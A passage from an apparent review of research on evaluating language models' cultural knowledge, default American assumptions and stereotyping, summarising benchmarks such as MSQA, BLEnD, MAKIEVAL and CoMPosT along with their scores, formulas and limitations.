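The researchers selected the questions for difficulty and tested models from the summer of 2025, so the 44.5% does not measure how often chatbots fail at everyday tasks. The answer key is also open to some doubt, because Chinese nationals who had studied the languages wrote the Japanese, Korean, Spanish and English items. The writer of the Japanese items had lived in Japan for one year.

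*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 newer models on 1,064 questions in 11 languages. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources, and each has a single short answer that does not change over time. The researchers found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so a model can rarely succeed by translating what it learned in English. A language model acting as judge receives the correct answer and checks whether the tested model's reply contains it.

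Chen and colleagues count refusals to commit separately from wrong answers. Their main score, F, combines the percentage correct on all questions with the percentage correct among those the model attempted, as F1 combines precision and recall:

| Model | Correct | No definite answer | Wrong | Correct when attempted | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 2.6 | 29.6 | 69.6 | 68.7 |
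| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 1.7 | 43.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 34.1 | 58.5 | 52.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 21.7 | 64.5 | 49.0 |

GPT-5.5 ranks above Claude Opus 4.7 on F but gave twice as many wrong answers. Someone preparing for a funeral in an unfamiliar country might well prefer the model that declines to answer more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge, which is a small reason to doubt its lead. But a judge that has the correct answers has little room for bias towards its own, and the lead is 13 points.

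Overall scores also hide large differences between languages. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French and 11.3 in Chinese. Its predecessor had scored 43.9 in Chinese, so the newer model is probably more reluctant to answer rather than less knowledgeable. Doubao 2.0 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, nearly matched Gemini in Chinese (55.7 against 56.8) but scored only 27.6 in Japanese.

Chen and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to training data. They compared two small models of the same size on the 84 French questions. CroissantLLM, built with a focus on French, answered 11 correctly (13.1%), and the general multilingual Qwen3-1.7B answered 3 (3.6%). With so few correct answers, this is only weak evidence, but it fits the pattern in the larger models.

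Models' stated confidence gives users little warning of these gaps. When they reported more than 90% confidence, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time. Web search, tested on only a few models, raised GPT-5.2's score by four or five points but did not raise DeepSeek V3.2's.

### Problems with the answer key

Translation can produce questions that make no sense. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, found that BLEnD contains a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in China, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving. BLEnD's annotators could mark such a question as inapplicable, and the multiple-choice version of BLEnD leaves out any question they marked this way for even one country.

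Chen and colleagues object that translated exams still test knowledge that is mostly of English-speaking origin. Global MMLU, a large English-language exam made available in 42 languages, labels its culturally sensitive questions so that researchers can separate them from questions in subjects such as mathematics. Lin and colleagues reused only the sensitive questions. These labels do not resolve the objection, because the questions are still about the same cultures.

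Another problem is that people in the same country give different answers. In BLEnD, the most popular answer received an average of 3.16 votes out of five. The multiple-choice version treats that answer as the only correct one, so on average, about two of the five local people asked did not give the answer marked correct.

CulturalBench avoids this by requiring four votes, but that changes what the benchmark covers. Suppose 60% of people in a country would endorse an option. The chance that at least four of five randomly chosen people endorse it is:

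5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.34

The filter would therefore reject such an option about two times out of three, compared with about one time in twelve if 90% of people endorsed it. The surviving questions are mostly about customs nearly everyone agrees on. A model could do well on them and still know little about customs that vary by region, class or generation.

Using countries as the unit makes this worse. Lin and colleagues define a cultural group as the population of a country or region, and acknowledge that this misses differences in religion, age, class and education. BLEnD includes West Java, Assam and northern Nigeria separately, but its five annotators sometimes came from the same locality, as Myung and colleagues note, so even unanimous answers may describe only one town.

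Answer keys can also reward clichés. Branco and colleagues point out that many BLEnD questions ask for a generalisation, such as what people in Greece do on New Year's Day. Any short answer will leave out exceptions, and the first one that comes to mind may be a stereotype found in tourist brochures. The 40% score of CulturalBench's guessing program suggests that a model can also gain points there by choosing whatever sounds most typical of the country.

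### Naming the country

Branco and colleagues also object that most benchmarks name the country in the question, while real users rarely do. They wrote 327 questions in European Portuguese about facts that anyone raised in Portugal should know, without mentioning Portugal. An example is "In what year did the republican revolution take place?" They chose questions whose answers would differ in other Portuguese-speaking countries, and called the set Tuguesice-PT. For comparison, they made a Portuguese version of 232 BLEnD questions. They ran both sets with and without an instruction to assume a Portuguese context, and scored the percentage of correct answers:

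| Model | Tuguesice-PT | With instruction | BLEnD in Portuguese | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |

Telling Gemini which country was meant more than doubled its score on Tuguesice-PT, but made no real difference on the BLEnD questions, which already named the country. Gemini could evidently supply many of the facts, but did not do so until it was told the country. A test that always names the country would miss this failure, which is a common reason answers are generic.

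The point is clearer with the two 70B models, because Gervásio is a version of Llama with further training on Portuguese. Without the instruction, Gervásio was 14 points ahead of Llama, but with it Llama was slightly better. The extra training seems to have changed the model's default country rather than its knowledge of Portugal.

Branco and colleagues treat the score without the instruction as the true measure of cultural alignment, which is debatable because Portuguese is also the language of Brazil, Angola and Mozambique. In many of these questions, the only cue to the country is the European variety of the language. A model that asked which country the user meant would lose the point, even though asking might be the best reply. Reporting both scores seems more useful, because it would separate what a model assumes from what it knows.

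### The objection that culture is not trivia

*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviews the limitations acknowledged in 57 papers on culture and language technology. The most common was covering too few cultures (40% of papers). Others included categories too coarse to show differences within a group (28%) and data that could not track changes over time (12%). Zhou and colleagues think that these problems recur because the field lacks a theory of culture, and that larger datasets will not fix them.

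Zhou and colleagues propose a theory from sociolinguistics, the study of language in society, in which people create and contest culture as they interact. They describe an exchange between two Latina students at an American high school who belong to rival gangs. One asks in Spanish what the other is looking at, and the other tells her not to speak Spanish because hers is not good enough. Both treat Spanish as a sign of being Mexican and are arguing over who can claim it. A quiz question about which language Mexican Americans speak would not capture any of this.

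They also argue that datasets of cultural "facts" collected from online discussion mainly record stereotypes. Many people in the American Midwest call a fizzy drink "pop". Saying "pop" can be a sign that someone is from there, but knowing that Midwesterners say it is a separate kind of cultural knowledge, which outsiders can also have. Online discussion mostly supplies this knowledge about a group. It shows what people find worth remarking on, leaves out habits that nobody mentions, and can preserve an outdated image of the group.

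This argument is strongest against datasets that software collects from the web. It applies less to BLEnD, whose answers come from people who have lived in the places it covers. It still partly applies, because BLEnD's questions are about what is common in a whole country, and respondents have to rely partly on their impressions of their compatriots. MSQA's rule that answers must not change over time also excludes much of what Zhou and colleagues mean by culture.

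For practical purposes, they recommend localisation, which means deciding what an application is for and who will use it before testing it. A recipe app might need information on which local ingredients can replace others. For a health chatbot, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality, and adapting to a patient's presumed culture could stereotype the patient.

Despite these objections, fixed-answer tests are useful for finding gaps in local knowledge with little effort. Chen and colleagues call this knowledge "necessary but not sufficient" for cultural alignment, since a model can learn the facts and apply them badly, but cannot reliably interpret a local reference it hasn't learned. In the apology example, a model that treats *otsukaresama deshita* as "I am sorry" will fail however well it handles the relationship between the two colleagues. A low score is informative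 if the answer key is sound, but a high score is much less informative because the test doesn't measure whether the model applies what it has learned.

### Knowledge and respect

In *AdaCultureSafe*, Kang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested both what models know about a culture and how respectfully they reply to hostile requests about it. They collected 4,800 short descriptions of customs in 22 countries from the Chinese foreign ministry and two guides to other cultures. For each description, a language model wrote about five multiple-choice questions and five hostile requests, which people then checked. For example, one description defines "face" in China as honour, good reputation or respect. One multiple-choice question is about what "face" means, and one hostile request is to argue that the Chinese should abandon it for Western-style directness. Two language models scored how respectful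 the replies were.

GPT-4o-mini answered 93.2% of the knowledge questions correctly but scored only 51.4 out of 100 for respect. Qwen3-Max had a similar knowledge score, 94.4%, but scored 84.6 for respect. Within each of the seven models tested, the correlation between knowledge of a custom and respect for it was close to zero, between −0.05 and 0.03. Models also didn't give correspondingly more respectful answers for countries where their knowledge scores were higher.

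The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because all seven models answered more than 80% of the knowledge questions correctly, and such high scores cannot show much about the effect of knowing less. Kang and colleagues therefore also put false cultural information into the prompts. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 49.7%, but its respect score rose from 55.6 to 62.1. If its respectful replies had depended on knowing the customs, the score should have fallen.

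The respect score is also fairly narrow. A user may have good reasons to ask for a critique of a custom, but a model that complies will score badly. The difference between GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Max may therefore partly reflect how readily they comply with loaded requests, rather than how they treat a culture in ordinary conversation. Qwen3-Max also wrote the requests, and both models served as the judges.

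In a final experiment, Kang and colleagues trained Llama to prefer replies that were respectful and drew on relevant cultural facts. The replies it was trained to avoid included offensive ones and polite ones with no cultural content. Its respect score rose by 12 points, while its accuracy on the knowledge questions rose by only 0.2.

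## Measuring how generic an answer is

Recognising a generic answer requires comparing it with the answers the same model gives other people. Several methods automate this kind of comparison, so they can cover millions of texts without a person judging each answer.

Two invented replies to the person from Japan who wants to apologise to a colleague can help test these methods. The decorated reply suggests wearing a kimono, serving the colleague matcha and quoting *The Tale of Genji*, but contains no apology. The plain reply is for a user who has explained that both colleagues work in Toronto, speak English together and dislike fuss. It offers this wording: "I sent the client the wrong figures on Tuesday. I'm sorry. I've sent her the right ones." A measure of competence should score the plain reply higher, because it suits the user's situation and the decorated one is useless.

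### Changing the country in the question

The simplest method is a substitution test, which keeps the question fixed and changes only the nationality. Bhatt and Diaz (2024), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, ran it on six models, including GPT-3.5, with 193 nationalities. They asked for explanations of 345 topics ("Explain elections to an Indian person in English") and for children's stories on 35 topics, and sampled five replies to each prompt. They measured how far two texts differ as follows:

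word edit distance = fewest words to insert, delete or replace / words in the longer text

For example, "In India the parliament has two houses" and "In Canada the parliament has two houses" differ in one word out of seven, so the distance is 0.14.

A model rarely produces the same text twice, even from the same prompt, so some of this distance is due to chance. Bhatt and Diaz therefore also compared replies for the same nationality with one another. In all six models, texts varied more across nationalities than within one, so the models were responding to the cue. Stories generally varied more than explanations. The amount of variation differed more by topic among explanations than among stories, probably because elections work differently from country to country, while inertia is the same everywhere.

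To see what had changed, Bhatt and Diaz looked for words that were frequent in one country's texts and rare in the others. GPT-3.5's explanations of politics mentioned the Lok Sabha for Indians and the Bundestag for Germans, and its stories for Indian children featured peacocks and boys called Raj. But the list for Germans also included "notably", and the list for Nigerians included *simba*, which means "lion" in Swahili, an East African language. None of the top 15 words in the politics texts for Chinese readers named a Chinese institution. Bhatt and Diaz did not check whether the adaptations were correct.

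They also tested whether models wrote similar texts for countries with similar values in surveys. The correlations were weak, slightly positive with Hofstede's scores and slightly negative with the World Values Survey. A model's position on a cultural map is therefore a poor guide to how it adapts its writing.

The decorated reply would do very well on the substitution test. For an Italian user, the kimono might become a good suit, the matcha an espresso and *The Tale of Genji* a line of Dante. The plain reply would stay the same, so its distance would be zero, just like that of a truly generic answer. The test can show that an answer doesn't change with the user's country, but a person still has to judge whether it should.

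This kind of decoration is common. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The Norwegian stories had fjords and forest spirits, and the Palestinian ones had olive trees. Yet in country after country, someone in a small town or village solves a minor problem by reviving tradition and organising the community. In one story for Ghana, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the old ways, so the protagonist holds a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances.

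Rettberg and Wigers used one small model and a very short prompt. They closely read the stories for only a few countries and sampled stories for many others. Even so, they found a sameness across the stories that a count of changed words would miss, because the names, trees and landscapes all differ.

### Counting named things

A more informative approach is to identify the local things in a text and where they come from. *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automated this for 13 languages, 19 countries and regions, and six topics: food, drinks, clothing, books, music and transport.

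They begin by asking a model for a short text, for instance about a person from China having dinner, and collect 500 replies to each prompt. GPT-4o mini then extracts the relevant entities, such as dishes and ingredients, and labels each as specific (spaghetti) or general (pasta dishes). Next, software looks up each entity in Wikidata, a public database in which every item has one identifier across all languages. This means that the English and Chinese names of a dish count as the same thing. Some names are ambiguous ("lemon" can be a fruit or a film), so the software follows Wikidata's categories upwards and keeps an item only if they lead to the right topic. Finally, it retrieves details such as the country of origin and calculates the scores:

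specificity = entities associated with the country / all entities

diversity = number of different entities

consensus = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The last formula is Jaccard similarity, where A and B are the sets of entities a model mentions when it receives the same request in two languages. Suppose the English texts about dinner in China mention dumplings, fried rice and kung pao chicken, while the Chinese texts mention dumplings, kung pao chicken, mapo tofu and tomato with egg. Two of the five distinct entities appear in both sets, so consensus is 0.4.

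The real scores were lower, from 0.11 for Mistral to 0.21 for the larger of two Llama models. For two sets of the same size, a consensus of 0.2 means they share only a third of their entities. Some of the mismatch is probably chance, because a rarely mentioned dish may turn up in just one sample. But the language of the request clearly has a large effect on what a model associates with a country.

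Measuring diversity revealed the most extreme case of repetition. When Zhao and colleagues asked in English for a text about an American and a book, *To Kill a Mockingbird* appeared in 499 of 500 outputs in one setting. Each text is unobjectionable on its own, so a user who asks once would have no reason to suspect that almost everyone else got the same book. The texts would also get a nearly perfect specificity score, since the novel is American.

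Diversity was somewhat higher when the request was in the country's own language, averaging 26.5 different entities compared with 23.6 in other languages. Zhao and colleagues had expected this, because local writing probably describes a country in more varied ways than foreign writing does, but they found many exceptions across models, languages and topics.

The extraction step seems reliable. Native speakers checked samples in four languages, and its F1 was between 0.91 and 0.95. The database step is weaker, since 26% to 36% of entities, depending on the topic, had no match in Wikidata. Many of these were books, songs or dishes that the model had made up. The scores use only matched entities, so they exclude invented dishes without penalizing the model for them. They would also exclude a real dish that Wikidata lacks.

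All three things in the decorated reply are associated with Japan, so its specificity would be perfect. The plain reply names no dish, garment or book, so its specificity would be undefined, because the calculation divides zero by zero. Zhao and colleagues limit their claims to concrete things such as food and music, which excludes most of what matters in an apology.

### Comparing how familiar a statement is

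Many cultural practices have no name to look up. The Conceptual Cultural Index, which Ohashi and Iyatomi (2026), in *Conceptual Cultural Index*, introduced, works on whole sentences. A language model estimates how common the content of a sentence is in each of several countries, from 0 to 1. Ohashi and Iyatomi average three runs and calculate:

CCI = score in the target country − average score in the other countries

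The result is close to 1 for something found only in the target country, close to 0 for something equally common everywhere, and negative for something more common elsewhere.

One of the test sentences is about picking up a small bowl and bringing it to one's mouth. Suppose a model gives it 0.9 for Japan, 0.6 for China, 0.1 for South Korea and 0.2 for the United States. The average of the other three is 0.3, so the index is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If the comparison countries were Brazil, France and the United States, each with 0.2, the index would be 0.7. Users can choose whether "Japanese" should mean different from neighbouring countries or only from distant ones. In the actual test, which used OpenAI's gpt-oss model, the median index for Japanese sentences was 0.70 with the neighbours included and 0.82 without them.

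To validate the index, Ohashi and Iyatomi had GPT-5 write sentences about Japanese culture and about everyday life in general, such as taking milk out of the refrigerator. They checked these by hand and kept 200 of each kind. They then calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen Japanese sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen general one. Guessing gives 0.5. As a baseline, they simply asked each model how specific the sentence was to Japan:

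| Scoring model | AUC, direct question | AUC, index |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.803 | 0.796 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.816 | 0.884 |
| llm-jp 3.1 13B (Japanese) | 0.768 | 0.908 |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B (Japanese) | 0.842 | 0.945 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.963 | 0.956 |

The index most helped the two models specialised in Japanese. With gpt-oss, the strongest scorer, the direct question worked just as well. But the index also shows which countries produced a score, so a reader can see where the model may have gone wrong.

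This is a fairly easy test, because GPT-5 wrote the sentences to belong to one group or the other, and Japan was the only target country. The index is still useful for examining benchmarks. Ohashi and Iyatomi applied it to 1,119 questions from a test of Japanese common sense and found that 583 scored 0.1 or less, so over half had little to do with Japan specifically. Qwen answered 94% of those correctly, but only 87% of the questions that scored between 0.8 and 0.9.

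A sentence about serving matcha to a colleague would score high on the index, and one about sending a client the wrong figures would score near zero. Stereotypes can also distort the index, because its estimates come from a language model rather than from people in Japan. If the model strongly associates Japan with deep bows and talk of shame, a sentence recommending them will look authentically Japanese.

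### Which country the default resembles

Many researchers suspect that generic advice is American advice that isn't identified as American. To test this, they leave the country out of the prompt and check which country the answer fits best, by comparing it with the answers given when the prompt names a country.

In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." for five concepts. They collected 20 metaphors per concept for each of five countries, and another 20 with no country named (the default). They used a second model to turn all 600 metaphors into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. For each concept, they then compared the default's distance from the American metaphors with its distance from the Japanese, Chinese, Indian and Brazilian ones.

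The default was significantly closer to the United States in six of these 20 comparisons and significantly closer to the other country in two (Japan on success and Brazil on freedom). The other 12 showed no significant difference. With 20 tests, one or two would probably look significant by chance. The five strongest results all pointed towards the United States, but they concerned only time and death. The results for family showed no sign of an American default.

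Distance from the default is also a poor sign of cultural depth. Of the 20 Indian outputs about death, 17 compared death to a clay pot that shatters, so that the air inside merges with the sky. The image comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, so it is authentic and very specific. But the model kept producing nearly the same metaphor, even though it had been instructed to avoid clichés.

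Larger studies give stronger evidence of a default. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to rate how appropriate people would find 150 everyday scenarios. When no society was named, three models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States, and the fourth model's were second closest to its ratings for the United States. These default ratings were not especially close to Americans' own survey answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among 90 surveyed societies, depending on the model. The default therefore resembles how the models portray American norms, which may differ from what Americans think.

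Two other studies support this. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared patterns of activity inside small open models with typical patterns for 22 countries and regions. When a creative-writing prompt named no culture, 33.1% of responses were closest to the US pattern and 26.9% to the UK pattern. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found that models mostly write American English unless told otherwise, and that asking for British English reduces this tendency but doesn't consistently remove it.

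*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for people who want advice. The study tested three open models on 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries, such as what a host should do when a guest hands over a wrapped present. In Indonesia, according to the guide used in the study, people do not open gifts immediately. Two model judges were given the documented norm and judged whether the advice agreed with it. When the prompt named no country, the advice agreed with the norms of five English-speaking countries 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often than with those of other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points.

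Part of the original gap may come from the source of the norms, the Cultural Atlas. It is an Australian guide, and its writers may have picked out foreign customs because they differ from Australian ones. But Arif and colleagues found a similar default without using a judge. They measured how much a model's internal state changed when they added a country to the prompt, and in all three models, adding the United States changed it least.

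This test would probably assess the decorated reply correctly, because the judges compare the substance of the advice with a norm and would find no usable apology. But it could wrongly fail the plain reply if the documented Japanese norm calls for a formal apology, since that norm doesn't cover two informal colleagues in Toronto.

### Asking for advice in another language

In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) studied how the language of a request affects ordinary advice. They wrote 20 questions based on real chatbot conversations, on topics such as sleeping better, investing retirement savings and preparing for a job interview. They asked five open models these questions in English, Chinese, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew, and collected ten replies per question. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 5 for completeness, language,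 accuracy, practicality and safety.

Replies in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were generally worse than those in the other three languages. To check whether the judge just preferred some languages, Jain and Chopra translated some English replies into Hindi and some Hindi replies into English. The replies first written in English still scored higher, which suggests that the Hindi advice itself was poorer. Training can improve a model's Hindi advice. Sarvam-M and Magistral are versions of the same Mistral model, but Sarvam-M, which its makers adapted for India, did comparatively well in Hindi.

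The content of the replies also changed with the language. Jain and Chopra translated all the replies into English and had a model assign each to one of six cultures. It usually chose the culture that matched the original language. They conclude that language and culture are "entangled", so the choice of language also changes the cultural assumptions in the advice.

The judge's task was easier than this suggests. It had to choose one of six cultures, which matched the six languages, and could not answer "none in particular". A translated reply may keep an idiom, a currency or a slightly foreign phrase that reveals its origin, even if the advice is the same. The judge also had instructions to look for signs such as individualism or respect for hierarchy, which may have encouraged it to classify replies by stereotype. One of the questions also contained a cultural cue, since it gave the price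 of a house in lakhs, an Indian unit of 100,000.

Language probably still has some influence, because Zhao and colleagues found that even when a request named no country, the answers tended to mention things from places where people speak the language. That may suit someone who asks in Hindi how to invest and wants to hear about Indian tax rules, but it is less useful for advice on sleep. Prompts in the local language also did not bring out finer distinctions. When Eriksson and colleagues prompted their four models in Arabic about Algeria and Saudi Arabia, none reproduced the differences the survey had found between the two countries.

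### Why specificity is not competence

In Jain and Chopra's results, the advice given in Hindi was more recognisably Indian than the advice given in English, but generally worse. A measure of specificity would rate the Hindi advice higher without detecting its lower quality.

These measures assess how a text relates to a country, but competence depends on how an answer relates to a person and what they are trying to do, so better databases and stronger scoring models would not solve this problem. The person in Toronto needs a short apology in English, and each Japanese detail a model adds would make the message more specific but less suitable. Training a model to maximise specificity would probably lead it to add many more cultural details, such as kimonos.

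The measures are much more useful for finding answers that deserve a closer look. If a model gives the same reply about funeral etiquette to people in Accra, Seoul and Naples, the substitution test can pick out that reply from the answers to thousands of questions. Someone who knows the customs can then judge whether it suits any of the three cities.

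## Stereotypes when a model is told the culture

Naming the country in a prompt fixes many generic answers, but it can also push a model towards stereotypes, so researchers have tried to measure both effects together.

### The explicit–implicit gap

Most pumpkins in Japan are green. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green". The model could give the local answer, but asking in Japanese was not enough to get it.

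Veselovsky and colleagues call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap. To measure it, they varied the language of the prompt and whether it stated a country:

| | Prompt in English | Prompt in Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| No country stated | No cue | Implicit cue |
| "I live in Turkey" | Explicit cue | Explicit cue |

They did the same for France, Russia and Bangladesh. Each question had a local and an American option. One asked whether the user's name was more likely to be Sergey or Bill, and others concerned cities, food, drink and customs. The gap is:

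gap = accuracy in English with the country stated − accuracy in the local language with no country stated

Across seven models from 2024, the gap was mostly above 10 percentage points and reached 68 points for Aya-8B in Bengali. The gap was smaller for larger models, at 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the 27B version.

This formula changes two things at once, so a model that reads Bengali badly would also show a large gap. A further test suggests that poor reading is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The researchers kept the local language and put a single word before the question, such as "Baklava" or "Lira" for Turkey. The gap became much smaller in every model and language, which suggests that the models mainly lacked a strong enough cue.

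Perhaps a model should not always close the gap. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names when the prompt stated no country. Declining may be better than guessing a stranger's name from their language.

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) uses "explicit–implicit gap" in a second sense, to mean the difference between the beliefs a model states when asked and the associations in the text it writes.

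Newer models still have trouble with implicit cues. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman et al., 2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, with questions such as "When does the tax year end?" in 12 languages. In the 11 languages other than English, the models gave the American answer 50% of the time, though only 26% would be expected from cases where it was also correct locally. The most common problem was fairly mild. In 17.5% of responses, a model added the American answer to a correct local one, and in another 6.5% it replaced the local answer with the American one. The American bias was stronger in models with instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, than in the same models without it.

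For *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations containing cues such as a purchase from Fnac.com, which suggests a French user, and then asked models for a temperature, distance or price shown in a picture. The best model in each family, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could name the user's country about 80% of the time with one cue and almost always with two. But the models were much slower to switch to that country's units. Stating the country narrowed this gap between recognizing the country and using its units for all but one model, an older Llama. Telling models to work out the user's background before answering also narrowed the gap, though they still had to infer the country themselves.

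### What naming the country costs

Miao and colleagues chose units of measurement because they are a fairly safe thing to adapt. A French user almost certainly wants Celsius. Stories and advice carry more risk, and Veselovsky and colleagues tested this with 24 open-ended prompts, such as a story about a boy and his kite. They sampled 30 replies to each prompt, with and without a stated country, and measured how alike the replies were by the average cosine similarity of their embeddings. A higher number means less variety:

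| Model | No country stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.337 | 0.368 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.333 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.301 | 0.332 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.298 | 0.323 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.324 |

Every model's replies became more alike, but the changes are small. GPT-4o's rise of 0.007 is barely larger than the standard error of each figure (0.006), so it may be due to chance. The smaller models' rises of about 0.03 are more convincing, though nobody has shown whether a reader would notice them.

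Users would also want some of this loss of variety. One prompt asks for "a recipe for a local dish". When the user hasn't mentioned a country, a model can choose a dish from anywhere, and one of Gemma's choices was a Tuscan bread soup. A user who has mentioned living in Turkey has ruled out most of those dishes. Another prompt asks for an explanation of photosynthesis for a five-year-old, and there is little reason for that answer to change with the country.

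GPT-4o then compared pairs of replies and picked the one that relied more on stereotypes. Gemma 2 9B's stereotype score for Turkish rose from 0.003 to 0.222 when the prompt stated the country. But in a separate comparison, GPT-4o judged the replies more faithful to Turkish culture (0.083 to 0.267), and both scores rose in all five languages. A kite story that could happen anywhere has almost no cultural detail that could be stereotyped or faithful. The near-zero starting score therefore partly reflects missing cultural content, and the increase does not show that the added details were wrong. The ratings also depend on what GPT-4o learned about Turkey.

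Researchers have since examined related effects but have not repeated this comparison on 2026 models. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) had five models, none newer than Gemma 3, write children's stories for 193 nationalities on 125 topics. They distinguish templated localization, which puts local names and objects into a standard plot, from holistic localization, which also changes the plot and values. Two templated stories about honesty might have Mark return extra change after baseball in Chicago and Biren do the same after cricket in Bangalore. A holistic version might have Biren, a tired auto-rickshaw driver in Mumbai, turn back through the traffic to return a passenger's bag.

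A classifier trained to guess the nationality from the story was nearly perfect for GPT-4o mini, with an F1 of 0.968. Deleting the 11% of the vocabulary most strongly associated with each nationality reduced its performance to chance. For the other models, the figure was between 9% and 17%. The remaining text often contained the same phrases, such as "there lived a young boy named", which appeared for all 193 nationalities.

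The shared template is loose. With the local words masked, two GPT-4o mini stories for different nationalities shared only about 2.1% of their four-word sequences. But two stories for the same nationality shared only 2.5%, so the country made little difference to the wording beyond the local markers. Because this method compares wording, it could miss a change of plot told in similar phrases or a stock plot told in new ones.

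### Three faults that look alike

"Stereotyped" can refer to at least three faults in these studies, and each needs a different remedy.

A false generalisation is a claim that is untrue of the group, or true of some members but stated as true of all. A reader can identify it from a single reply, such as advice that a Japanese apology must include a deep bow and talk of shame.

A detail can be accurate and still be overused. Norway has fjords, so a story set beside one doesn't misrepresent the country. It becomes a problem when a model puts fjords in story after story, or mentions them where they are irrelevant, such as in a reply about a tax return.

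Loss of variety within a group means that a model's answers show too narrow a range of people and opinions. Suppose a model writes 30 stories about Turkish grandmothers, with different dishes, towns and objects in each, and every grandmother is devout, gentle and devoted to housework. Each description may be accurate for the woman in that story, but Turkish grandmothers differ from one another far more than these 30 characters do.

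Correcting a false claim does not fix the other two faults. Replacing the fjord with a lesser-known Norwegian landmark reduces overuse, but the people in the stories may still all think alike.

### Measuring caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) presents a formal test for caricature. A text is a caricature if it is recognisably about the group (individuation) and plays up the group's supposed characteristics at the expense of the topic (exaggeration). The name stands for context, model, persona (the kind of person the model has to imitate) and topic.

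One of their cases is a nonbinary person posting a comment about computers and electronics. GPT-4 wrote 100 comments for each of three prompts:

- a nonbinary person commenting on computers (the target)
- a person commenting on computers (topic only)
- a nonbinary person commenting, with no topic given (persona only)

To measure individuation, Cheng and colleagues train a classifier on 80% of the target and topic-only comments, then test whether it can tell which of the two kinds each remaining comment is. Accuracy near 50% means the persona made no detectable difference, so there is no caricature. People in different groups may have different things to say, so high accuracy is not a fault in itself.

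For exaggeration, they find the words that best distinguish the persona-only comments from the topic-only ones, and use the embeddings of these words to draw an axis from "computers" to "nonbinary person". Each set of comments gets an average cosine similarity to this axis, and the score is:

exaggeration = (target − topic only) / (persona only − topic only)

As an invented example, suppose the averages are 0.18 for the target, −0.10 for topic only and 0.30 for persona only. Exaggeration is then (0.18 + 0.10) / (0.30 + 0.10), or 0.7, so the comments are closer to what the model writes about nonbinary people in general than to what it writes about computers. GPT-4's actual comments showed this pattern. They focused on identity and LGBTQ+ activism, while the comments by "a person" were about electronics.

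Exaggeration was highest for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health and fell as the topic became more specific. The story tests use short, general prompts, so a user who describes a particular problem in detail may get less caricature than those tests suggest.

The test would catch the reply about kimonos, matcha and *The Tale of Genji*, because it is full of references to Japan and contains no apology. It might miss the advice about bowing and shame, which stays on the subject of apologising. Cheng and colleagues report a similar problem. One comment that GPT-4 wrote as a woman, with no topic given, praised a new vacuum cleaner for making her cleaning easier. The comments by "women" contained various gender stereotypes but had low caricature scores.

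Models also don't always exaggerate cultural differences when a prompt names the group. Eriksson and colleagues found that models underestimated how much everyday norms differ among 90 named societies. A model can therefore include national symbols in its stories and still make the societies' norms too similar.

### Measuring flattened groups

None of the measures so far compares the variety in a model's answers with the variety in real people's. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares written answers from 3,200 participants in the United States with those of four models, including GPT-4. For each of 16 identities, such as Black women, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision, the researchers collected answers from people with that identity, from outsiders imitating them, and from the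 models answering in the same role.

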